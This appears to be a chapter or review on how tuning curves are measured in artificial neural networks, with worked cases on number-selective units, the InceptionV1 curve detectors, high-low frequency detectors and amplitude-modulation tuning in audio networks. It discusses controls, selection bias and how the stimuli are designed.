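If each value has several images, the experimenter should shuffle the labels of individual images, which also tests whether the response is consistent when other properties change. Shuffling can't detect a confound. For example, if images with more dots also contain more white pixels, a unit that responds to white pixels will still pass the test.

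To test whether training produced the tuning, the experimenter runs the same stimuli and analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network will likely show some tuning too, because a small random filter is rarely balanced in all directions and so tends to respond most strongly to some orientation. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in a version of AlexNet whose convolutional layers had random weights. If trained and untrained networks give similar curves, the tuning is still real, but training isn't needed to explain it.

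The remaining control is to use held-out stimuli. The experimenter chooses the tuned units and their preferred values with one set of images, then draws the curves with another. Without this step, selection alone can produce a clean curve.

Suppose that 16 stimulus values have no effect on any unit, so that each unit's 16 average responses are random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 16 will be about 1.77 on average, and the other 15 will average about −0.12. An experimenter who labels the largest as the unit's preferred value, then averages a thousand units with the same label, gets a clear peak above a flat floor. The error bars are small because there are many units, and rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1 hides how small the peak was. The peak disappears when the same units are measured again with new images. Units that are tuned keep a peak,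 but usually a lower one, because the selection favoured units whose responses happened to be high at that value.

Noise alone, though, produces a spike without gradual slopes on either side. Slopes appear when neighbouring values evoke similar responses, which happens whenever the images for those values look alike. An image of 20 dots looks more like an image of 22 dots than an image of 2 dots, so even a network with random weights responds more similarly to 20 and 22 dots than to 20 and 2.

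### The dispute over number neurons

Monkeys and crows have neurons that each respond most to a particular number of items. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) reported similar units in a convolutional network trained only to classify photographs. They showed it dots in 16 quantities from 1 to 30, using three sets of images. The standard set had dots of roughly constant size. One control set kept the total area of the dots and their density constant. The other varied the shapes of the items and, for larger numbers, kept the outline around the whole group constant. Each set had seven images for each quantity, for a total of 336.

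For each unit in the final convolutional layer, they ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether differences between groups of responses are larger than the variation within groups would produce. They called a unit number-selective if it met two conditions:

- the number of items had a significant effect (p < 0.01);
- neither the image set nor the interaction between set and number had a significant effect.

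Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. The team grouped these units by preferred number, averaged each group, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. The curves looked very much like those from monkeys, and their width was nearly constant on a logarithmic scale. The team does not mention in its methods using separate images to draw the curves.

If the responses were pure noise, about 1% of units, or roughly 370, would pass this test. The total of 3,601 is almost ten times that, so chance doesn't explain the overall result. The curves for some numbers are much less secure. If 370 accidental units were spread evenly over the 16 numbers, about 23 would prefer each number. The team found 25 units that preferred 18 items, 24 that preferred 20, 19 that preferred 22 and 21 that preferred 24, which is about what chance predicts.

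Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 images per combination instead of seven, the share of selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. They concluded that the original finding came from too small a sample and that the network has no number sense.

The fall to zero must come from the second condition, so it doesn't show that the effect of number was an accident. More images make a real effect easier to detect, and even pure noise would leave about 1% of units passing the first condition. With 80 images per combination, the test detects slight effects of the image set that it could miss with seven, and so excludes units that could have counted as invariant. Zhang and Wu showed that the units' responses depend at least slightly on the appearance of the dots, but a significance threshold doesn't measure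 how large that dependence is. A better measure would compare the share of each unit's variation that number explains with the share that the image set explains.

Units can pass the strict test, however. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units were selective. About 60% remained selective with 100 images per combination. Even this network depended heavily on appearance. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when dot sizes varied 50% more than in training.

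Zhang and Wu's other experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that learning about objects produces number units. They gave the network random weights, showed it as many images as Nasr and colleagues had used, and found that 12.8% of units passed the test, more than in the trained network. Pooled curves from two kinds of random weights also resembled the monkey data, so the resemblance is not evidence that training produced the tuning.

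Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) had a similar result with AlexNet but interpreted it differently in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They randomly rearranged the trained weights within each convolutional layer, which preserves their values but destroys the learned patterns. Number tuning still appeared, and they proposed that an innate number sense might arise in a similar way, without learning.

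A unit can prefer an intermediate number without doing anything like counting. Suppose one input to a unit gives 0, 6, 9 and 10 for 1, 2, 4 and 8 dots, and another gives 10, 8, 5 and 0. Their sum is 10, 14, 14 and 10, and with a bias of −9 the unit responds with 1, 5, 5 and 1. Nasr and colleagues argued against this kind of explanation because units with steadily rising or falling responses made up only 0.5% of their final layer and 0.9% and 2.3% of the two layers before it. But they counted only units that had already passed the test for number selectivity. This left out any unit whose response rises with both number and total area, although such a unit could still feed a number-tuned unit.

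Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, tested the network again with 600 images of zero to four dots, or 40 per combination. They did not discuss Zhang and Wu's critique, but their larger sample is relevant to it. In the trained network, 10.47% of units passed, far more than the 2% that Zhang and Wu had found with half as many images per combination. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Nasr and Nieder used a much smaller range of numbers. They also added random noise to every convolutional unit, since the image with no dots would otherwise always give the same response. The noise makes small effects of the image set harder to detect, so more units can pass the condition that Zhang and Wu's larger samples had made stricter.

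The untrained network again had more selective units, 16.91%. Nasr and Nieder argue that its tuning was less mature, because more of its units preferred the smallest or largest number shown and the standard error of the normalized responses was 0.35, compared with 0.043 after training. On their account, number tuning exists before training and becomes more regular with it, a weaker claim than the title of the 2019 paper suggests.

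Both papers also tested the selected units on new images. In the 2019 paper, a small network that received only these units' responses classified whether two images contained the same number of dots with 81% accuracy (chance was 50%). A similar test in the 2021 paper gave 80%, with almost the same accuracy on each control set. These results are good evidence that the units together carry information about number that transfers to new images of the same kinds. They don't show that each unit's tuning curve would keep its shape, because a classifier can combine many units that each depend partly on number and partly on appearance.

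Training may matter more with realistic images. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* compared trained and untrained versions of AlexNet and concluded that how groups of units encode the number of objects in a scene depends on experience with images. Objects in a scene, unlike dots on a plain background, have to be separated from their surroundings, and the paper suggests that learning to do this allows the network to represent their number.

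## Worked case: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

Layer mixed3b (3b) of InceptionV1 contains ten units that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. The network was trained only to sort photographs into categories, not to find curves. Researchers noticed this family of units in 2018 and published their study of it in 2020. They had first expected the study to take a week, but it took months. Curves were a useful test case partly because they are easy to draw. Claims about curve detectors also fall between the claim that networks contain edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and reports of units for ears or faces, which many doubt.

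*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the ten units as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. It excludes units that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral, and units for straight lines or sharp corners. Much of the detailed work concerned a single unit, 3b:379 (channel 379 of layer 3b), because some experiments took a lot of manual labour.

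### Optimized images

Every image the researchers optimized for one of these units contained a curve. Unexpectedly, the two sides of the curve also had bright, opposite hues, and short lines stuck out from it at right angles, an effect the researchers called combing.

To look for a second preferred pattern, they optimized several images at once with a diversity term, the reward for variety that had exposed one GoogLeNet unit's preference for fur. In the version that *Feature Visualization* describes, the program first computes a table for each image $p$,

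$$G^{(p)}_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\, a_j(x,y)$$

where $a_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$. An entry is large if the two channels tend to be active in the same places. The diversity term is then

$$C = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q \neq p} \frac{G^{(p)} \cdot G^{(q)}}{\|G^{(p)}\|\,\|G^{(q)}\|}$$

Each fraction is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and 0 when they have no entries in common. The program maximizes $C$ together with the unit's activation, so the images are more varied but activate the unit somewhat less. Since the table sums over positions, two images with the same features in different places count as similar.

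Even with this pressure, all the images contained curves, so the unit probably doesn't respond about as strongly to a second, unrelated pattern, unlike the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The search could still miss a weaker second response because it looks only for high activations.

Combing remains unexplained. It might reflect the spokes of wheels and the marks around clock faces, or help the network detect fur. It could also be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors out of edge detectors. The researchers also saw it in networks trained on photographs of places, so it is not specific to ImageNet.

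### How often the unit fires

Across the dataset, 3b:379 had an average pre-activation of about −200 and fired in about 11% of cases. Its positive activations followed an exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in activation divides the frequency by the same factor, so strong responses were very rare.

The researchers then sampled images at random from each level of activation. The strongest responses came from curves that resembled the optimized image. Weak positive responses came from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or at a slightly wrong angle. Responses around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45° off the preferred orientation. The most negative pre-activations, which a plot of activations alone would not show, came from curves more than 45° off.

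### Labelling 800 images by hand

One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images into four groups without seeing the unit's responses to them. He drew a fixed number from each band of activation 100 wide, so that rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. The groups were:

- curves, with an orientation similar to the optimized image's and running across most of the picture;
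- imperfect curves, which had at least one clear defect, such as an angle interrupting the arc;
- opposing curves, more than 45° from the preferred orientation;
- unrelated images, with no curve.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, with curves producing the highest activations. But the labeller had put many images that activated the unit into the unrelated group. To find out why, the researchers used attribution, which divides a response among its causes. A unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum, so the contribution of each unit in the layer below is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. They visualized these contributions by optimizing an image for all the contributing units together, and in many cases this revealed a faint curve in the original that the labeller had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer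 tell a faint curve from an illusion.

The researchers suggest that in such cases the unit is better than a person at finding curves. The attribution pictures support this less than they seem to, because much of the unit's input comes from earlier curve and line detectors. A picture of what excites those detectors will tend to look curved even where something else activated them. A second labeller who did not know the hypothesis would have been a more independent check.

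Labelling error also made it hard to summarize the results in one number. When the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs, the unit responded weakly or not at all to most of the images labelled as curves. A small rate of labelling mistakes is enough to produce this result. Suppose a perfect detector sees a million patches, of which 1,000 contain the right curve, and fires for exactly those. If the labeller wrongly sees a curve in 1% of the rest, he adds 9,990 false curves, and the detector appears to find only 1,000 out of 10,990, or 9%. The researchers chose not to publish a precision–recall curve, which plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of targets found, because this kind of error would dominate it.

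Instead, they weighted each case by its contribution to the unit's expected activation,

$$E[a] = \int a\, p(a)\, da$$

where $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$. Silent cases contribute nothing, and a response twice as strong counts twice. With an exponential distribution, responses above twice the average firing level make up 14% of the cases in which the unit fires but 41% of the expected activation. The measure makes sense because the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, so a stronger response has a proportionally larger effect there.

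By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling error and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. The faint curves suggest they may be right, but nobody counted these errors, and 45% is a lot to explain with them. The figure supports the claim that the unit responds mainly to curves, but it is too low to establish that the unit responds only to curves.

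### Rotating photographs

Photographs can also show whether the ten units form an equivariant family. The researchers took dataset examples that excited a unit, rotated them, and recorded every unit's response at each angle. Plotting these responses on one graph gives a joint tuning curve. Each unit had a roughly bell-shaped peak around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, the next unit's rose.

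As the photographs that most activate one unit are rotated, its activation falls and its neighbour's rises, which means that the units respond to rotated versions of the same feature. If each unit had instead detected a different thing that happened to include a curve, such as a clock rim for one and the edge of a bowl for another, rotation would have lowered the first unit's activation without raising its neighbour's. Ten separate tuning curves would not rule out that explanation. Rotation doesn't show that the shared feature is the curve, since everything else in the photograph rotates with it.

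### Drawing the curves

The researchers drew synthetic curves, varying their orientation and curvature. They plotted each unit's response as a heat map with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other, so each map contained an orientation tuning curve for every curvature tested.

Very simple drawings produced strong responses. The best ones, whose orientation and curvature resembled those in the optimized image, reached up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Such a response would be practically impossible if activations were normally distributed, but with this distribution it is only rare. If the unit is silent 89% of the time and its activations are exponential otherwise, the standard deviation is about 0.46 times the average activation when the unit is active. A response of 24 standard deviations should then occur roughly once in half a million cases, assuming the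 exponential shape holds that far out. The drawings therefore easily pass the drive check.

The region of strong response on the heat map was a triangle, narrow for nearly straight curves and wide for tightly bent ones. The reason is geometric. A straight line has one direction along its whole length, while a full circle contains every direction. An arc of length $L$ and radius $R$ turns through an angle of $L/R$ radians, so a 60-pixel arc contains a 29° range of directions at a radius of 120 pixels, 57° at 60 pixels and 115° at 30 pixels. Suppose, as a simplification, that the unit responds whenever some part of the arc comes within $\delta$ of its preferred direction. It then responds over a range of orientations

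$$w = \frac{L}{R} + 2\delta$$

With $\delta$ = 15°, the three arcs give ranges of 59°, 87° and 145°. The width grows in proportion to the curvature $1/R$, which produces a triangle. The orientation tuning width of 3b:379 therefore depends on the radius.

The triangle was unevenly filled, with thin, wispy bands. Crossing a band could change the response by several standard deviations, even though the two drawings looked almost identical. The researchers took this as a sign that curve detectors are fragile, and saw the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. They expect a search for damaging changes across all possible pixel values to reveal worse fragility, since two properties were enough to reveal this much.

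The source of the bands is unsettled. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of the high-frequency noise in optimized images to pooling and to strided convolutions, in which the window moves several pixels at a time. These operations produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient, so neighbouring pixels can have quite different effects on a unit. The same unevenness may cause the bands, because turning an arc by one degree changes which pixels it covers. Shifting each drawing by fractions of a pixel and averaging the responses would test this. If the bands disappeared, that would suggest they come from the pixel grid rather than from the unit's preference for particular orientations.

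The bands limit what we can conclude from the map. The broad triangle is reliable because it is based on many drawings. But the maximum of 24 standard deviations is the highest of many points on an uneven surface, so a typical curve of the same orientation and radius may produce a noticeably weaker response.

### Outlines, solid shapes and colours

The researchers repeated the sweep with solid shapes instead of outlines and with different colours. These changes had little effect on the units' responses, which confirmed what the photographs had suggested.

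Comparing responses to outlines and solid shapes helps distinguish curve detectors from boundary detectors. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, layer 3b also contains boundary detectors that can look like edge or curve detectors at first glance. These combine several cues, including changes in colour and in the fineness of texture, to find where one object ends and another begins. A solid shape differs from its background and so has such a boundary, whereas a thin outline has the same background on both sides. A unit that responds to both is therefore less likely to be a boundary detector.

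The curve detectors are largely invariant to colour. Their optimized images had opposite hues on the two sides of the curve, and Olah and colleagues say the units prefer the two sides to differ in colour, so the response cannot be exactly the same for every colouring. This preference is consistent with the invariance if a unit keeps its preferred orientation while its response grows or shrinks with the colours.

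### Straight edges, angles and everything between

Curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. At the extreme, the narrow end of the triangle, they respond partially to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, within a narrow band of orientations. This raised the possibility that 3b:379 was not a curve detector and instead responded to any shape with an edge at the right orientation.

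The researchers could not test every possible shape, so they tested one close to a curve, an angle made of two straight arms meeting at a corner. They varied the angles in the same way as the curves. The heat map showed two separate lines instead of a filled triangle. On each line, one arm of the angle was aligned with the unit's preferred direction. If the outline turns by 60° at the corner, the arms point 30° to either side of the angle's overall orientation. One arm is therefore aligned when the whole figure is 30° clockwise of the preferred orientation, and the other when it is 30° anticlockwise. In between, neither arm is aligned, and the response drops. An arc that turns through the same 60° contains all the directions in between, which is why the heat map for curves shows a filled triangle.

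The responses were strongest when the two lines met at the angle that most resembled a correctly oriented curve. A detector of single edges should respond equally well whatever the angle of the second line, provided that the first is aligned. This unit responded more when the second line also fitted the curve, so the angle test weakens the single-edge hypothesis.

This evidence is weaker against the possibility that the unit detects any bend in the right direction, sharp or smooth. To test that, the researchers drew a series of shapes in which the corner became rounder step by step until it was a smooth arc. The strongest response rose at each step, and the gap between the two lines gradually filled in. If any bend were enough, rounding the corner should have made little difference. The series also explains why the unit responds partially to edges and angles, since they contain part of what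 a curve contains.

Both tests are limited to edges, angles, curves and blends of these. They show that curves activate the detectors more strongly than the most similar shapes do. A shape with more parts, such as a spiral, could in principle activate them even more, although the optimized images show no sign of one.

### Echoes, gaps and a false curve detector

InceptionV1 has curve-detecting units in four consecutive layers: conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. To compare whole families of these units, the researchers introduced the radial tuning curve, a polar plot in which the angle shows stimulus orientation and the distance from the centre shows response strength. Each unit appears as a lobe, with empty sectors at orientations that no unit covers.

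Drawing a tuning curve requires a rule for reducing the responses to many images at each orientation to one number. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies the plot to networks that process an image as a set of patches, takes the largest response at any patch in any image with that orientation. A maximum is easy to read and doesn't penalize a unit for preferring one radius. But it can hide a fragile response, because a single drawing that happens to fall on a favourable band sets the value for its orientation.

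The curve detectors in conv2d2 are small. Some prefer several nested curves, and others respond to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The units in this layer respond strongly around one orientation and weakly around the orientation 180° away. The researchers called these weaker responses echoes. The curve detectors in 3a also have echoes, but those in 3b do not.

The shape of an arc suggests why echoes occur. Turn an upward arch upside down, and its middle is still horizontal. A unit that depends partly on the direction of the line and partly on which way it bends will therefore give some response to both. For example, let the bend contribute $2\cos\theta$ to the pre-activation, where $\theta$ is the distance from the preferred orientation, and let the line contribute $3\cos 2\theta$, which repeats every 180°:

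$$z(\theta) = 2\cos\theta + 3\cos 2\theta$$

The pre-activation is 5 at the preferred orientation, −3 at 90° on either side, and 1 at 180°. Rectification leaves a large peak at the preferred orientation and a second peak, a fifth as high, at 180°. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the curve detectors all read from one continuous representation of curves, and reports that this representation contains additional components that repeat in this way.

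Even so, a sizeable echo complicates the label of a unit in 3a, because the unit also responds, though less strongly, to its preferred curve turned upside down. This would be easy to miss in photographs, because the strongest examples would all show the curve in its preferred orientation.

The radial plot for 3b revealed a different irregularity. It had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, orientations at which none of the ten units responds strongly. Part of the explanation is that the layer also has double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help to fill the gaps. The claim that the family covers every orientation thus depends on who belongs to it. With only the ten clean units, coverage is patchy. Adding the double detectors improves it, at the price of admitting units whose response doesn't say which of two curves is present.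 (Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later filled several of the gaps with features learned by a sparse autoencoder.)

Unit 4a:406, in the last of the four layers, shows how synthetic stimuli can mislead when used alone. It responds to synthetic curves like a detector of upward-facing curves, except that it also responds at two other angles. From these curves alone, the researchers might have classified it as a slightly messy curve detector. But the dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and the extra responses, which looked like noise, were part of what it detects.

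The researchers call the choice between "curve detector" and "rim detector" a matter of judgement, because the network moves from abstract shapes towards objects in 4a. But a curve detector should respond to a well-oriented arc wherever it occurs, while a rim detector should respond more when the rest of the rim is present. Completing the arc into an ellipse one step at a time would test this in the same way as the series from angle to curve.

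### Which claims rest on the drawings

The researchers based their causal claim, that the curve itself drives the unit, on optimized images and attribution. As Olah and colleagues point out, everything in an optimized image is there because it made the unit fire more. But that includes the combing and the opposite hues, so the image alone cannot show whether the curve would be enough without them. The plain drawings, which contain no clock, spokes or fur, still produced some of the strongest responses a unit gives, so they support the causal claim at least as well as the optimized images and attribution do.

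As the researchers say, the evidence that the curve detectors respond to curves in general comes mainly from the drawings, at least for radius, fill and colour. They also claim that the detectors generalize across textures, but the evidence for this comes more from the variety of photographs that excite the units.

Testing the family claim required both kinds of stimulus. Rotated photographs showed that the units respond in turn as a curve rotates, and the synthetic drawings showed where there are gaps in the orientations they cover. The drawings corrected this claim more than the other three.

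The drawings support purity only indirectly, by explaining some of the weak activations. Edges and angles excite the unit because they are partial curves, so those responses do not count as signs of a second function. The rest of the argument depends on the diverse optimized images, the labelled photographs and the network's weights. On the weights, *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that curve units with hand-set weights respond much like the originals to the same drawings. Olah and colleagues accept that some other stimulus might excite the units, but conclude that it would have to be rare or have a weaker effect.

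## Sweeping frequency in images and sound

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to the shape of a line. One layer earlier, in mixed3a, fifteen units respond to a difference in texture. Testing them requires stimuli that vary in spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness alternates across an image. Fur, print and thin stripes have high spatial frequencies, while an out-of-focus background has only low ones.

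A grating's frequency is the number of light–dark cycles in a given distance. A grating with 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image has 0.125 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 8 pixels. An image of that width can show at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Physiologists count cycles per degree of visual angle, so comparing a network with an animal requires deciding how many degrees a pixel covers. In the mouse digital twins of *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, a pixel covers 1.5°, so a grating with one cycle every 8 pixels has one every 12°.

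### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* measured the tuning curves of fifteen units using synthetic images with a fine texture on one side and a coarse one on the other. It plotted each unit's response against the image's orientation and the ratio between the two textures' frequencies. Each unit responded over a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full 360°.

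The full circle matters because a half-turn puts the border back in the same place with the two textures swapped. A unit that detects any change of texture across a vertical border would respond to both versions, so its orientation curve would have two peaks. Many units in the next layer seem to work this way, since their weights from the high-low units are similar for both arrangements of the textures. A single peak shows that a unit's response depends on which side has the fine texture.

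The second axis is the frequency ratio. The end where the ratio is 1 serves as a check. Both sides then have the same texture, so a unit that depends on a change in frequency should show no orientation preference. The rest of the axis shows how large the frequency difference must be for a preference to appear, and whether the preferred orientation stays the same as the difference grows.

But the ratio doesn't determine the two frequencies. A ratio of 4 could mean 5 and 20 cycles across the image, or 20 and 80. A unit might therefore need one particular fine texture on its left instead of responding to fine textures in general. Varying the two frequencies separately would test this.

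### Separate curves for the inputs

The researchers measured frequency curves for the units that feed the detectors from the previous layer, conv2d2. They found that the same two groups of units feed all the detectors, one apparently for fine textures and the other for coarse ones. Fine-texture units excite a detector on the side where it prefers fine texture and inhibit it on the other side, while coarse-texture units do the reverse.

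To check that these groups were real, the researchers factorized the weights, approximating them as

$$W_k(c,i,j) \approx h_c\, S^{H}_k(i,j) + l_c\, S^{L}_k(i,j)$$

where $W_k(c,i,j)$ is the strength of the connection to detector $k$ from channel $c$ at offset $(i,j)$. The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ measure how much each channel contributes to the high-frequency and low-frequency factors, and cannot be negative. The spatial maps $S$ can be positive or negative, and their arrangement determines the detector's orientation. The sum $\sum_c h_c a_c$, where $a_c$ is a channel's activation, then gives the response of the high-frequency factor, and the same sum with $l_c$ gives that of the low-frequency factor.

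Neither factor should need a border between textures, so each stimulus in this sweep had only one texture. The researchers varied the texture's frequency from one to ten cycles across the image and also varied its orientation. The responses depended on frequency and changed little with orientation. The researchers then averaged over orientation to get one frequency curve per factor. The high-frequency factor responded to fine textures and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones. The full map is needed to show that orientation had little effect, because the averaged curves could have looked the same if each factor had responded at only a few angles.

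The researchers acknowledge that this cosine texture was not exactly rotation-invariant. It looks the same after a quarter-turn but different after an eighth, so the stimulus could cause some of the remaining effect of orientation. Averaging removes this effect from the frequency curve but does not identify its source. Filtered noise, which has no built-in direction, would be a better texture for the test.

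The high-frequency factor also appears to respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, which a frequency sweep alone would not show. This response may be why those colours appear on the high-frequency side of the detectors' optimized images.

The architecture of InceptionV1 may make the factors look unusually clean, because signals from conv2d2 to mixed3a pass through a step with only a few channels, which gives the weights a structure similar to the factorization. But the researchers found pairs of high- and low-frequency factors in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and report that the factors appear even without this bottleneck. Their evidence in these networks comes from weights and optimized images rather than new frequency curves.

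They found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. The detectors are individual units, and each network's set covers the full circle. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places has candidates for three directions. All these networks learned from photographs, which often show sharp objects against blurred backgrounds. The researchers acknowledge that a network trained on artificial images might not develop such units.

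### Frequency tuning after training on blurred images

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) tested how the sharpness of training images affects frequency tuning. They trained eight architectures in three ways: on clear images only, on a weak-blur mixture (69.4% clear images), and on a strong-blur mixture (a fifth clear images).

They then showed each network 1,500 gratings, combining 25 frequencies from 4.48 to 112 cycles per image with 15 orientations and 4 phases. They averaged each channel's responses over orientation, phase and position, and took the frequency with the highest average as the channel's preferred frequency. Preferred frequencies were highest in networks trained on clear images, intermediate in weak-blur networks, and lowest in strong-blur networks. Blur training also broadened frequency tuning in most networks,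 particularly in their middle layers.

The direction of the shift is convincing because it follows the amount of blur, but the exact preferences at the low end are less certain. The frequencies increase in equal steps, so 13 fall between 56 and 112 cycles, but only two fall in the range from 4.48 to 8.96. The strongest blur reduces contrast by more than half above about 6 cycles per image, and only one tested frequency is below that. A unit that preferred 2 cycles would probably have been recorded as preferring 4.48.

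The broader tuning could partly come from averaging over orientation, if blur training made a unit's preferred frequency vary more with orientation.

Strong-blur networks also relied more on shape. Given images with the outline of one object and the texture of another, they chose the outline over 60% of the time, whereas networks trained on clear images mostly chose the texture. The strong-blur networks also coped better with many kinds of noise, though not with fog or reduced contrast. Jang and Tong believe that the shift towards low frequencies is a key reason. Their results fit this explanation, but blur training changes much else in a network, and Jang and Tong did not change the frequency tuning by itself.

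Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found a smaller effect. Blur training improved recognition of low-frequency features but barely improved recognition of global shape. Their network extracted features common to sharp and blurred images but did not combine high and low frequencies the way human visual cortex does. The amount of blur may explain part of the difference, since Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks also relied only slightly more on shape.

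A later study of rat vision, *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (2025), used one of Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks as a control. The study blurred its test images to match rats' poor eyesight, so they differed from the sharp photographs usually used to train image classifiers. Showing coarse gratings to a network trained on sharp photographs creates a similar mismatch.

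Both the training images and the architecture influence frequency tuning. The eight digital twins in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* were trained on the same data, but their units' preferred frequencies were distributed differently.

### Sweeping the modulation rate of a sound

A sound's acoustic frequency is how fast its pressure wave oscillates, which we hear as pitch. The sound also has amplitude modulation, a slower rise and fall in loudness, like that of syllables in speech. The modulation rate is the number of these rises and falls per second.

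Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019), in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, measured tuning to modulation rate in a network as auditory physiologists do in animals. Their network had 13 layers of 128 units and took raw sound waveforms as input. It sorted 0.19-second segments of animal and environmental sounds into 18 categories with 45.1% accuracy. The test stimulus was eight seconds of noise,

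$$s(t) = \big(1 + d\,\sin(2\pi f_m t)\big)\, n(t)$$

where $n(t)$ is white noise, $f_m$ is the modulation rate and $d$ is the depth of the modulation. Physiologists often modulate a tone at the neuron's preferred acoustic frequency, but many of the network's units had no single preferred frequency. White noise avoids this problem. Its average mix of acoustic frequencies also stays the same at every modulation rate, so a change in that mix can't explain a unit's tuning. The team averaged the results over 16 samples of noise.

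They measured two tuning curves for each unit, one for its average activity at each modulation rate and one for its synchrony, or how closely its output followed the rises and falls in loudness. Synchrony is the vector-sum index again, with the phase of the modulation in place of the angle and the unit's output at each time step as the response. For example, a unit whose output is steady during each sound but largest at 10 Hz has tuned average activity and no synchrony.

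The outputs could be as low as −1, so the team added 1 to all of them before calculating synchrony. This lowers the scores. For example, an output that varies smoothly between −0.2 and 0.2 is shifted to between 0.8 and 1.2 and scores 0.1, whereas one that varies smoothly between 0 and a maximum would score 0.5. The scores are therefore hard to compare with those from recorded neurons, but the rate at which synchrony peaks is less affected.

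In the first two layers, all the curves were flat. In the third and fourth layers, some units synchronized more strongly to some modulation rates than to others. From the fifth layer upwards, units synchronized to progressively slower modulation, and clear tuning in average activity appeared from the ninth layer. Similarly, in the auditory system, neurons closer to the cortex synchronize to slower modulation, and more of them signal the modulation rate by how much they fire.

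The team compared the network's layers with published data on seven regions, from the auditory nerve to the auditory cortex. For both synchrony and average activity, they measured how similar the distributions were for units' best modulation rates and for the rates at which responses began to fall, then averaged the four scores. Lower layers best matched early regions, and higher layers best matched regions nearer the cortex.

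The scoring method accounts for part of the match in the lower layers. Only one of the four distributions was available for the auditory nerve. For each of the three missing distributions, a layer scored 1 if it had no measurable values either. A layer whose curves are all flat therefore scores 1 on those three and 0 on the fourth, for an average similarity of 0.75 to the auditory nerve. The first two layers had only flat curves, so their match is weak evidence that learning to recognize sounds produces tuning like the brain's.

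The results for the middle and upper layers are stronger evidence, because they depended on training. Before training, no unit was clearly tuned. When the team trained networks on shuffled category labels or scrambled waveforms, the middle layers lost their resemblance to the auditory system. When they trained a network to copy its input instead of classifying it, no layer resembled the regions nearest the cortex. Across 39 architectures, more accurate networks tended to match the auditory system better (ρ = 0.51). During the training of one network, this correlation was 0.84, but accuracy and similarity both rose over time, so they would correlate strongly even if they were otherwise unrelated.

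The network's units did not resemble auditory neurons in their tuning to acoustic frequency. Auditory neurons usually have one sharp preferred frequency, while many of the units had several or a more complex pattern. The inner ear separates frequencies mechanically before any neuron responds, and the network had no such stage. The team concluded that a sound-recognition system can develop brain-like modulation tuning without this mechanical separation.

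In *Human-Like Modulation Sensitivity Emerging through Optimization to Natural Sound Recognition*, Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2023) later asked whether similar networks could account for human hearing. They simulated listening tests in which a person hears two or three sounds and picks the modulated one. A simple classifier made the choice using the time-averaged activity of all the units in one layer. They then compared the shallowest modulation each layer could detect at each rate with human thresholds.

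Layers around the tenth were the most similar to people, and untrained networks were not similar. Averaging over time removes synchrony, so the classifier had to rely on average activity. In the 2019 network, average activity had clear tuning only from the ninth layer upwards.

The team also trained networks on sounds with the natural rises and falls in loudness flattened. With this training, the thresholds no longer resembled human ones. Poor training is an unlikely explanation, because in the simplest version of the test these networks recognized sounds about as accurately as networks trained on the loudness pattern alone. Natural loudness patterns in the training sounds therefore seem necessary for human-like sensitivity.

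### A two-part receptive field in mice

The high-low frequency detectors may have a biological counterpart. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs and trained networks to predict them. For each neuron, they then computed 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of the maximum. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons' responses averaged 75% of their response to the single best image.

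For many neurons, the images varied in only one part of the receptive field. That part responded to almost any crop from a particular texture, while the other part needed a fixed pattern. To test this, the researchers combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture in new images. In living mice, these images evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images, compared with 31% for images that used random crops of a texture throughout. In 76.5% of the neurons, the part with the variable texture preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part.

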